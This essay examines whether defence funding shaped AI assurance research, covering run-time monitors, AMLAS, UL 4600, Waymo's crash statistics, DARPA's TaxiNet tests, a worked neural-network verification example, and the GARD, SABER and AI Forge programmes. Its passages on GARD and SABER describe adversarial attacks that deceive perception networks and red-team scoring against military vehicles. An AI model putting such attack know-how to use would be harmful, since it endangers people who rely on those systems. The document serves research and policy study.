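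Besides adapting a fighter system for drones, NASA worked on how a drone should choose between conflicting safety monitors. One monitor may turn the drone away from a mast and towards closed airspace that another is meant to keep it out of. NASA's researchers gave their small test drone a ranking of consequences, which they called a "moral compass", so that protecting people took priority over protecting the aircraft, and safety could take priority over the mission. They tested it in flight in 2017. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then sponsored the next phase, on a larger drone, so civilian work also fed back into defence.

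ASTM published the standard in 2017. People from Boeing, GE Aviation, the FAA, the German Aerospace Center, AFRL and several universities and smaller companies contributed to the 2021 revision, which added worked examples and guidance on using several monitors at once. The first example is Auto GCAS, and an FAA specialist wrote another about an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. The German example, which is close to our cargo drone, is an unmanned freight aircraft that flies over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before it can reach a town.

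ASTM's catalogue lists the 2021 edition of *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* as active, and no later edition seems to have replaced it. It is less clear how much regulators rely on it. The 2017 text was written in the expectation that it would become one acceptable way to show compliance, subject to the authority's agreement in each case. The 2021 text notes that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. NASA and the FAA have also commissioned industry research on the idea, including *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which contains a case study of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Regulators have plainly taken the method seriously, but there is no public count of approved aircraft that depend on it.

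### What civilians paid for

Civilian sponsors have produced methods for learned components as well. Three of them tackle the problem from very different directions.

The University of York in England published AMLAS, its guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, in 2021. The money came from a programme that the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, had set up with the university. AMLAS has six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole machine to the deployment of the trained model, and lists the argument and evidence engineers should write down at each.

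For the drone, a team would start from the requirement never to land on a person. It would turn this into a requirement for the network, such as how reliably the network must detect someone lying on the pad from 30 metres up. The team would then have to argue that its training pictures were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, which would expose a collection with no pictures of snow. It would train the network, test it on pictures the developers had not used, and check that it still met its requirement inside the drone. AMLAS addresses the gap left when pictures replace a written specification, but it does not prove anything about the network.

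UL 4600 covers the whole of an autonomous product and deals mainly with driverless vehicles. UL, an American safety organisation that grew out of testing for fire insurers, published the first edition in 2020. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting with his company, Edge Case Research. The standard requires a safety case and lists many things the manufacturer must consider, including odd road users, worn sensors and people who misuse the vehicle. It does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case is sound, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicle in service for signs that an assumption was wrong.

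Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, counts crashes over millions of miles without a driver and compares the rate with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Few other developers could do this. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year, a distance the fleet has since exceeded several times over. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), and significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

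The company has an interest in the result, but its crash data come from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, so outsiders can check much of the work. Crash figures for human drivers are harder to establish because people do not report every minor crash, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

Comparing death rates takes far more driving. Americans suffer roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for test landings, even 56.7 million miles without a death would have ruled out only rates above 5.3 per 100 million, about four times the human figure. Ruling out the human rate itself would have taken about 230 million miles without a death. The comparison is also possible only after the vehicles are on the road, so Waymo needs other evidence to decide whether it is safe to start.

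### How much later, and in what form?

These civilian methods show that defence is not the only source of funding. A charity, a standards body and a company have all paid for serious work on learned components, the area where DARPA said the mathematics was missing.

The basic idea of run-time assurance would almost certainly exist too. Hobbs and colleagues write that people have "independently reinvented" it in many fields, under names including emergency braking, safety filtering and sandboxing. This is notable because Hobbs works for AFRL, which could easily have claimed the credit. For example, Europe's standard train control system calculates the distance a train needs to stop, much as the monitor does for a falling aircraft, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake in time.

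Civilian funding would have been less likely to produce Auto GCAS. An American avionics company developed a system around 1970 to keep airliners from flying into the ground, and the FAA soon required airlines to install it. That system warns the crew to pull up but does not take control. A warning is usually enough in an airliner, which has two pilots, but a fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a turn at nine times the force of gravity and be unable to respond. The Air Force therefore had a reason to develop a system that takes control, and it funded the work for decades before the system entered service.

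It is difficult to name a civilian sponsor that would have funded the same work in the 1980s. By the 2010s there were several candidates, because a drone has no pilot on board to warn and must avoid danger automatically. NASA had the engineers, the FAA wanted new ways to certify small aircraft, and drone companies wanted permission to fly. They could have designed the five-part architecture without a fighter programme, and would probably have arrived at something like F3269. But it would have come later, and without evidence as persuasive to a sceptical regulator as the dozen pilots whose lives the technology had saved.

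Defence money seems to have mattered most for long, expensive demonstrations that had no likely customer yet. For HACMS, civilian funders paid for the formally verified kernel and DARPA paid for the helicopter demonstration. A charity can afford to fund guidance such as AMLAS, which needs salaries and good case studies. Waymo's evidence cost far more, but the company could pay for the driving because it expected to sell rides.

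The comparison is weakened, though, because none of the civilian cases developed entirely apart from defence. Google hired the founders of what became Waymo largely from teams in DARPA's races for driverless vehicles. Koopman had worked on the safety and testing of robotic vehicles for the US military before he wrote UL 4600. York's safety engineers had long collaborated with British Aerospace, which made both warplanes and civil aircraft. Without any defence money, some of these people might have learned different things or gone into other fields.

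These links are easy to overstate, because a sponsor that once funded a researcher did not necessarily contribute to the researcher's later work. Waymo's method of comparing crash rates draws much more on road safety research and insurance than on DARPA's races. The safety cases behind UL 4600 and AMLAS have a long history in nuclear power and offshore oil, where accidents led governments to require them.

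Military funding can also displace civilian funding. NASA or the FAA might have funded run-time assurance sooner if the Air Force had not already been doing so, in which case the history makes defence look more necessary than it was. If military demonstrations instead persuaded civilian sponsors that the problem was worth their attention, the history could understate the role of defence. Readers cannot tell which happened from the acknowledgements in technical reports, which rarely give amounts. Tracing the history back from a successful standard also leaves out the proposals that civilian funders rejected and the military projects that led nowhere.

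Better evidence would come from places where defence funding stopped for reasons unrelated to the research. If a base closure or a change of government ended several assurance projects at once, someone could count how many found civilian sponsors and how long that took. The seL4 group is the reverse case, because its civilian support failed. Nobody appears to have collected enough cases of lost defence funding to estimate the delay. Without defence money, run-time assurance seems more likely to have appeared several years later than not at all, but the evidence does not justify a more precise figure.

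## Does the sponsor's problem change which methods are built?

Even if run-time assurance would have appeared without defence money, it might have taken a different form. Sponsors pay for answers to their own problems, and an army has to plan for an enemy who wants the machine to fail. Two lines of DARPA-funded work allow a comparison. Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, aimed to make vehicles with learned components safe. GARD and its successor in the field, SABER, deal with deliberate attempts to deceive AI. The best evidence of the sponsor's influence is what the researchers had to measure and what they could ignore.

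### Chance and malice

Suppose one picture in ten million makes the cargo drone's network detect a landing pad where there is none. A parcel company making 500 landings a day would meet such a picture by chance about once every 55 years, but an enemy who discovers one could put it on the ground the next day. The company mainly needs to know how often the failure will happen, while the army needs to know whether such a picture exists and how hard it is to find.

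To estimate a frequency, researchers need a good model of the world the drone will fly in, including how common fog and children on lawns are. To find a worst case, they need a search or a proof, and it hardly matters how likely each picture is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against deception, argues that the reason for doing the research should determine how to evaluate it. For example, stopping a real attacker from fooling a spam filter requires a different test from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. If military sponsorship changes the methods, we should expect defence-funded researchers to put more effort into worst cases and less into frequencies.

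### What Assured Autonomy asked for

At a briefing for bidders in August 2017, DARPA said the programme's goal was to guarantee safety properties "in adversarial environments". It gave both military and civilian reasons for the work, citing Pentagon reports on trust in autonomy, a fatal Tesla crash, and an estimate from the research institute RAND that conventional road testing could take 11 billion miles and 500 years. *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), an article in the trade publication Military & Aerospace Electronics, also gives a civilian example, that of unmanned aircraft sharing controlled airspace with passenger planes.

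DARPA wanted tools for designing and verifying learned components, monitors to watch them in operation, and assurance cases that a computer could check and re-evaluate while the vehicle was running. For example, the claim that a drone will not land on a person may depend on tests done in daylight. The reader of an ordinary safety case has to remember that condition. In a machine-checkable case, the engineers record it with the evidence, so that a program can withdraw the claim when the light fades. Other teams supplied the vehicles and set the test problems, and DARPA barred them from building the assurance tools.

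| Illustrative target | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system the tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, nothing learned | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing for monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
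| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth as many | a hundredth | a thousandth |

DARPA asked bidders to propose similar figures of their own. None of DARPA's targets measures resistance to an enemy, despite the wording of the goal, and a civil aviation authority could have set the same ones.

The example problem was more military, with an autonomous ship that had to obey the international rules for preventing collisions at sea while learning the tactics of a vessel trying to escape it. But DARPA required unclassified vehicles and planned to use two kinds to show that the methods did not depend on a single kind.

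In the end it used three vehicles. DARPA reported that by January 2020, HRL Laboratories had worked with the Army on a light military vehicle that used a laser scanner to tell the ground from obstacles. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania had worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. Boeing had provided a small aircraft that taxied by camera. All three vehicles have military uses, but civilians also need machines that avoid obstacles, inspect the seabed and taxi along runways. Collins Aerospace, which led one of the teams, described civil certification as a barrier for military aircraft too, because military buyers refer to the civil process.

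### The aircraft and its shadow

Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet, has a camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the angle between its heading and that line, and a hand-coded controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a network as having more than two million adjustable parameters.

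In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of the system in a flight simulator. Boeing gave the team's Berkeley members the network without telling them which pictures it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in its training data were. The team varied the time of day, cloud, rain and the aircraft's starting position, then let it taxi for 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Because it could start up to 8 metres to one side, the team gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there afterwards.

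In about 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft succeeded every time, which showed that the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

Some of the causes were easy to guess. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed and hid the painted markings. It was harder to explain why the network did worse on clear afternoons than on cloudy ones. The researchers noticed that after noon the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

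The team also retrained the network on the same number of pictures from a wider range of conditions. The best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, or about 24 runs in 4,000, down from about 360. Its performance no longer depended on the time of day, but it still failed at the runway crossing, so the team prepared another training set with extra pictures from that stretch.

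An aircraft that fails 17% of the time is far from ready for an airport, but the method works well on a civilian problem. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found could easily happen in reality, unlike many of those caused by tiny pixel changes in research on deceiving AI systems. A programme meant for adversarial environments thus helped find problems with morning light and shadows.

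The method is less useful for estimating frequencies. The researchers drew times evenly between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and put rain in a third of the runs, without using any airport's weather records, so the 55.2% figure is not the success rate an operator would see. Turning a list of hazards into a rate for a real airport takes further work, which matters more to a civilian regulator than to someone looking for the worst case.

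Boeing's taxiing problem has outlasted the programme, which DARPA had planned to end in 2022. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the line. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the line with 90% likelihood. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) used the same problem in a new simulator. A sponsor can influence a field for years by providing a convenient example. This could be a problem if researchers come to favour methods that suit a painted line, which is easier to recognise than a person lying on a landing pad.

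### A proof about a tiny network

Fremont and colleagues tested thousands of situations, but formal verification covers every input in a stated set. A network with two inputs is enough to show how. Let x₁ be the brightness of the landing pad's painted marking and x₂ the brightness of the ground around it, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network calculates

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

k = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

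y = 2h − k

and reports a pad if y is positive. The operation max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. Engineers call it a ReLU, and large networks may contain many thousands of them.

In one photograph, x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.2, so h is 0.3, k is 0.1 and y is 0.5. The network has found the pad. The engineer wants to prove that it will still find the pad if either brightness changes by up to 0.1, so x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

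The quickest method is to follow the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so k lies between 0 and 0.3. Therefore y lies between 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. These interval bounds allow a negative y, so they do not prove that the network always finds the pad.

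But y can never reach −0.1. h falls to 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.4, and k rises to 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. The interval method included −0.1 because it treated h and k as if they could vary separately.

The verifier can do better by splitting the problem where k changes from zero to positive. In the first case, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.6 and k is zero. Since x₁ is at least 0.4, x₂ can be at most 0.2, and since x₂ is at least 0.1, x₁ can be at most 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4, and y is between 0.4 and 0.8.

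Now suppose x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6. Then k equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, and the whole network reduces to

y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.6

This has a minimum of 0.1, when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3, and a maximum of 0.9, when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.1. Over both cases, y lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is always positive. The network will therefore find the pad at every brightness in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

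Large networks are hard to verify because each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so twenty could produce more than a million. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds than simple intervals give and split into cases only where they have to, a strategy called branch and bound.

### What the proof leaves out

If snow raises the brightness of the ground to 0.8 while the marking stays at 0.5, h is 0, k is 0.7 and y is −0.7, so the network misses the pad. The proof still holds, because the snowy picture is outside the set that the engineer chose. The aircraft's shadow on the runway would also be outside a set of small brightness changes.

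The proof also does not establish what is on the ground. A dark roof with a pale hatch might have the same two brightness values as the landing pad. The network would then report a pad, and the proof would guarantee that it still did so if the light changed slightly.

One way to narrow the gap is to choose a more meaningful set of inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for the taxiing aircraft, using a second network that generates runway images. A verifier can then consider possible positions of the aircraft instead of arbitrary pixel changes, and try to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. However, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so it does not cover shadows if the generator never produces them.

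An army and a parcel company can use the same mathematics to verify a system, but they are likely to want to verify it against different sets of input changes. Small changes to any pixel in any direction are a natural choice against an attacker who can alter images. Snow, shadows and a dirty lens matter more to an operator whose main concern is the weather. Verification researchers have worked mostly on small pixel changes, an emphasis that came largely from academic work on image recognition rather than from military influence. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate AI by controlling its input, some years before GARD.

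### Who pays for the verifiers

An annual competition shows how far these tools have come and who some of their supporters are. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University made in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

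Many of the problems are about civilian uses, such as recognising traffic signs, running electricity grids and predicting when equipment needs maintenance. Others concern malware and aircraft collision avoidance, which matter to both civilian and military users. No benchmark in the main track is plainly about a weapon.

The proofs still cover small sets. In one benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, the researchers allowed every colour value in a small photograph to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. They had trained the networks to resist such changes, but α,β-CROWN could prove the right answer for only about 35% of the test pictures. The tools can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that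 another program can check.

The funding came from military, civilian and corporate sources. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge three grants from the Air Force's basic research office, support from the Air Force Research Laboratory, a DARPA contract, five grants from the civilian National Science Foundation and a project of the German Research Foundation. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. The acknowledgements do not give amounts or cover the separate funding of every tool. The entrants also came from France, Britain, Australia and India.

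The DARPA contract is part of Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, the programme that Widder and colleagues criticised for helping to legitimise automated weapons. Some of the programme's money has supported people who compare tools on traffic signs and electricity grids. German and American civilian funders paid for the same work, so it is hard to argue that military money made the mathematics specifically military. This does not refute the criticism, because the same tools could help to certify a weapon.

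### GARD and the measurement of deception

DARPA (2019) introduced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme with a civilian example, a self-driving car whose network mistook an altered stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. Researchers were to develop defences, not new attacks, and test them only against attacks that others had published.

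The call also excluded general robustness to noise, so a team that wanted to study how rain degrades a camera would have needed another sponsor. DARPA explained that an attacker can reliably produce an input that would have a negligible probability under most models of random noise. The exclusion reflects the difference between an army, which has to plan for attackers, and a parcel company.

DARPA used two main scores. Let N be the network's accuracy when nobody is attacking, P its accuracy under attack without a defence, B its accuracy under attack with an established defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. The scores are

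recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose the drone's network normally finds 90% of landing pads, but only 10% under attack. An established defence raises that to 30% and a new one to 70%. The new defence regains 60 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its recovery is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The established defence regains 20 points, so the improvement is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Both results exceed DARPA's second-phase targets for images, which were 0.7 for recovery and 2 for improvement, but recovery is still below the final target of 0.95.

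A civilian buyer would find the recovery score odd. Suppose another network finds 50% of the pads on a normal day, none under attack, and 48% under attack with a new defence. Its recovery is 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96, which beats the final target, although the drone is useless. DARPA was judging defences rather than drones, and it also asked for other measures, including error rates and the computing power required. Even so, researchers could raise the main scores by undoing the effects of an attack, but not by making the network better on a normal day.

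In December 2021 the programme publicly released its tools, which included Armory, a testbed for running defences against known attacks, and a set of deliberately broken defences for researchers to practise on. Bruce Draper, the programme manager, compared this openness to cryptography, where letting everybody attack a design tends to improve it. DARPA (2021) says that the software library at the heart of Armory began outside GARD, as a way for academics to share tools. IBM and Google researchers contributed to the release. Civilian researchers and companies were plainly interested already, so DARPA strengthened an existing line of research more than it created a new one.

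The Pentagon's chief AI office received GARD's defensive tools in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). By then, the public tools had been available to anyone, including carmakers, for more than two years.

### SABER and the battlefield

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), begins with a sensible criticism of earlier research on deceiving AI. Researchers have mostly attacked AI in the laboratory, with full access to the model and complete control over its input. On a battlefield, the attacker may have neither, and distance, glare and bad weather can spoil the attack, so nobody knows how dangerous such attacks would be there.

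DARPA planned to assemble a red team to attack vehicles the armed forces might soon use. The team can combine physical, digital, cyber and electronic methods, as long as they affect the vehicle through its AI. It starts without passwords or a copy of the model and has to gain access itself.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing by the programme's manager, describes two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a ground vehicle driving itself across country. In the second, the team tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each.

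The programme scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants effectiveness to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% over the first experiment.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In the first experiment, the vehicle slows from 5 metres a second to 4, so P is 0.8. T and C are also 0.8, so effectiveness is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. By the last experiment, the team has reduced T and C to 0.3, but the vehicle still slows only to 4 metres a second. Effectiveness is now 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.075 + 0.075) = 1.82, an increase of 45%, which meets the final target. It is reasonable for a military tester to count this as progress, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is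 quick and cheap.

In the Assured Autonomy trial, the monitor stopped the taxiing aircraft when something obscured its camera, and DARPA counted this as a success. If SABER's vehicle stops for the same reason, the attackers score because its average speed falls. This makes sense for an army, since a vehicle that stops within range of the enemy may be destroyed, but a delivery robot on a pavement should usually stop when its camera is obscured.

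Conversely, an attack that kept the vehicle from detecting a person in its path might not slow it. P would stay at 1, and the formula would show no loss of performance. Bastian lists overall vehicle safety among the things attacks might affect indirectly, so the testers may record such an event, but the main score would not include it.

The programme also excludes language models. DARPA confirmed in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data, for instance by recognising objects in an image. DARPA expected such models to be widespread in military systems soon, and they are the right choice for a vehicle's camera. But SABER will produce little direct evidence about the commercial language models and AI agents that Hegseth ordered less than a year later.

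GARD developed defences, whereas SABER is "not interested in defense", according to the same FAQ, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. Researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, and anyone at the exercises needs a security clearance. These restrictions make sense because a detailed account of how to defeat a military drone would help anyone trying to do so. But they also mean that civilian engineers may never see the most useful result, which is how often attacks that work in a laboratory fail in rain and sunlight.

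DARPA planned to start in November 2025, so the first exercise should have ended around November 2026. DARPA had published no results by early December. Kitware, which also tests the theories in AIQ, won about $4 million to lead work on physical attacks. DARPA named DOT&E among the intended users of SABER's methods about two months before Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff.

### More than the examples

In Assured Autonomy, the sponsor seems to have changed the examples more than the methods. Most of the work would look the same if the evading ship were a ferry. In GARD, the examples were largely civilian, but DARPA changed what counted as success by leaving out noise and rewarding recovery from attack. SABER's researchers are building a red team that few civilian sponsors would ask for, one that combines several kinds of attack and gets credit for speed and low cost.

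This pattern suggests that the sponsor's influence grows as research gets closer to a weapon in use. Researchers can prove something about a network without considering who will use it, but to test a military vehicle they need a view of what the vehicle is for. However, SABER also came later, when researchers already had defences and public testbeds, so some of the change may reflect a field moving from the laboratory to the real world, as civilian research does too.

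The clearest difference is that researchers did not have to measure harm to bystanders or performance over a long service life. Neither was among Assured Autonomy's targets, and neither is part of the main scores in GARD and SABER. The civilian standard UL 4600 covers both. A city that licensed the same ground vehicle would want to know how close it came to pedestrians, including children and people in wheelchairs, whom its training images might underrepresent. The city would also want to know how the vehicle behaved after ten years, with scratched lenses, replacement sensors and dozens of software updates. Assured Autonomy's monitors could help with some of this, because DARPA asked for ways to detect when conditions drift away from the training data.

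No experiment appears to have tested the sponsor's influence fairly, by giving the same vehicle to two teams, one paid by an army and the other by a road safety agency, and letting each decide what to measure. The best evidence is therefore the calls for proposals, in which DARPA changes the measures of success more than the underlying mathematics. Those measures affect which methods are built, because researchers improve whatever the sponsor scores. For example, a team that has spent two years reducing a vehicle's average speed will have good tools for doing that, but may have none for determining whether the vehicle would have hit someone.

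## Does defence set the priorities of civilian research?

The scores in GARD and SABER apply only to the teams that DARPA pays. Defence would have much wider influence if it also shaped what civilian agencies fund and what universities study. The newest case is AI Forge, DARPA's joint programme with two civilian bodies, NSF and CAISI.

### AI Forge

The programme began with *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, in which the Trump administration called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with CAISI and NSF as collaborators. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does, such as which parts of the cargo drone's network made it mistake a roof for a landing pad. AI control covers techniques for keeping a system's behaviour within what its operators intend.

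Participants in a January 2026 workshop chose problems within these three subjects. DARPA reports that eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials reached a consensus on the problems, but it does not name the companies.

It also does not mention any university, although universities were to lead all the research. It lists no regulator of aircraft, cars or medical devices, no civil liberties group, and no independent evaluator such as METR. A regulator may have been among the other officials, and NSF and CAISI gave guidance, so civilians had some say. But the people who would have to rely on the results in a hospital or on a public road had no evident part in choosing the problems.

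DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges on 1 June 2026, five for each subject. Many would interest anyone who uses AI, whether a drug company or an air force. For example, researchers are to find ways to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, when the investigator cannot see inside the model. They are also to make models withstand poisoned training data, since nobody can check everything in a dataset taken from the whole internet.

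One challenge, on systems that keep learning from new data while in service (continual learning), contains a judgement that civilians might dispute. DARPA takes the position that the "operational benefits" of continual learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. A researcher who doubted that position would be applying to a sponsor that had already decided. An army whose enemy changes tactics every week may well be right to accept the risks. But an aviation authority could reasonably prefer software that stays as it was when inspectors approved it, and existing standards for airborne software assume that it will.

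DARPA openly seeks to influence people outside the programme, writing that the focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs. On the programme's web page, it also tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Companies may therefore influence the research agenda alongside defence, by helping to choose the tests that their own products will face.

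### The terms, and what has followed

On the day it published the challenges, DARPA also asked universities what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) offered projects of up to a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. Each university had three weeks to send a single reply, which had to state whether the university could support classified research and describe its partnerships with defence contractors. Nearly 130 universities replied.

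GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that operates the programme's website, gives the rules of the first funding round. The budget limit was $1.5 million, including overheads, and each university could submit one abstract on one challenge. A Governing Council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so a carmaker could use them without paying. These terms give civilians much freer access to results than those of SABER, whose researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

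The rules on who may take part are stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and every other foreign participant needs approval before the pitch. NSF, a civilian agency, puts no such condition on its ordinary research grants, so in this respect it has joined the programme on defence's terms. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all except NSF and CAISI belong to the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

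In August 2026 the site showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* included a second list of nine challenges, which added AI assurance as a fourth subject. One of the new challenges is to keep the case for trusting a system defensible as conditions change. No funded project appears to have been publicly announced by early December. AI Forge has thus changed what universities offer to work on, but there is no public evidence yet that it has affected the research they carry out.

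### Who had these priorities first

Civilian funders were paying for interpretability and adversarial robustness research before the White House assigned those subjects to DARPA. Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program* describes a 2024 pilot supported by NSF and the Department of Energy. Its five areas included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, and reducing their vulnerability to attack. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on both subjects as part of a large call for AI safety research. Defence seems to have taken this agenda from civilian researchers at least as much as they took it from defence.

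The 2024 pilot also covered controlling bias and aligning models with "societal values", but neither is among AI Forge's 15 challenges. The change of government is a more likely reason for dropping them than defence influence, because the Action Plan also directed NIST, a civilian agency, to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

CAISI shows that a civilian body can have security priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists among its duties evaluating AI for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and evaluating rival countries' AI systems. NIST could have given the centre these duties without pressure from the Pentagon. The president directs both, so when civilian and military research move in the same direction, the cause may be presidential policy.

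NSF has accepted, at least in public, that national security comes first. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads its technology directorate, said in NSF's announcement that AI Forge would benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans".

### From patient money to yearly scores

DARPA intends to revise the challenges every six months, so a doctoral student could see ten revisions during a five-year thesis. An earlier change of pace at the agency suggests how this might affect a field. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) examines natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced today's language models.

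They interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, for about an hour each, and asked them to compare the field when they started with the field now. They chose people of different ages, institutions and specialities, and asked each to suggest others. About 69% were academics and the rest worked in industry. The team first labelled passages of each interview by theme. Someone who had not been at the interview then applied an agreed set of labels, which the team revised every week as new themes appeared. To check that the changes people described had happened, the team also counted authors, citations and technical terms in the field's main archive of papers.

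The older academics remembered a small community around a few American institutions, funded by what one of them called "patient money". DARPA paid them without requiring deliverables or even a statement of work. They built small demonstrations, which impressed colleagues if no machine had done such a thing before. From the late 1990s benchmarks became dominant, and researchers competed to raise their scores on shared datasets. One interviewee credited this change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his approach as "show me the metrics" every year.

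Interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good for the field. Some complained that ideas that did not score well at once had lost their funding, and Gururaja and colleagues connect this with the decline of neural networks until 2011. If they are right, this was an enormous setback, since neural networks now underlie almost all of AI. Others welcomed the change. One said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and others said that it had weeded out methods that researchers liked for their "elegance" but that worked badly. However, neural networks also made their comeback largely by winning on benchmarks, most famously in an image-recognition contest in 2012.

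It is less clear how much of this DARPA caused. Only one interviewee credited Tether. Others named two of the agency's programme managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a tribute to Wayne dates the shift to the mid-1980s, closer to the date in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. These accounts are consistent if DARPA introduced common tests in the 1980s and later made yearly scores a condition of funding. But some interviewees thought benchmarks had arrived with methods from statistics, and others thought the field had become too big for people to judge work by reputation. The archive had 715 authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, so growth is a serious alternative explanation. Counting papers can confirm that a practice spread but cannot identify the cause.

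The sample may also understate the damage. Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers, and most worked at successful Western universities. Someone who left research after their idea lost its funding in 2002 would not be among them.

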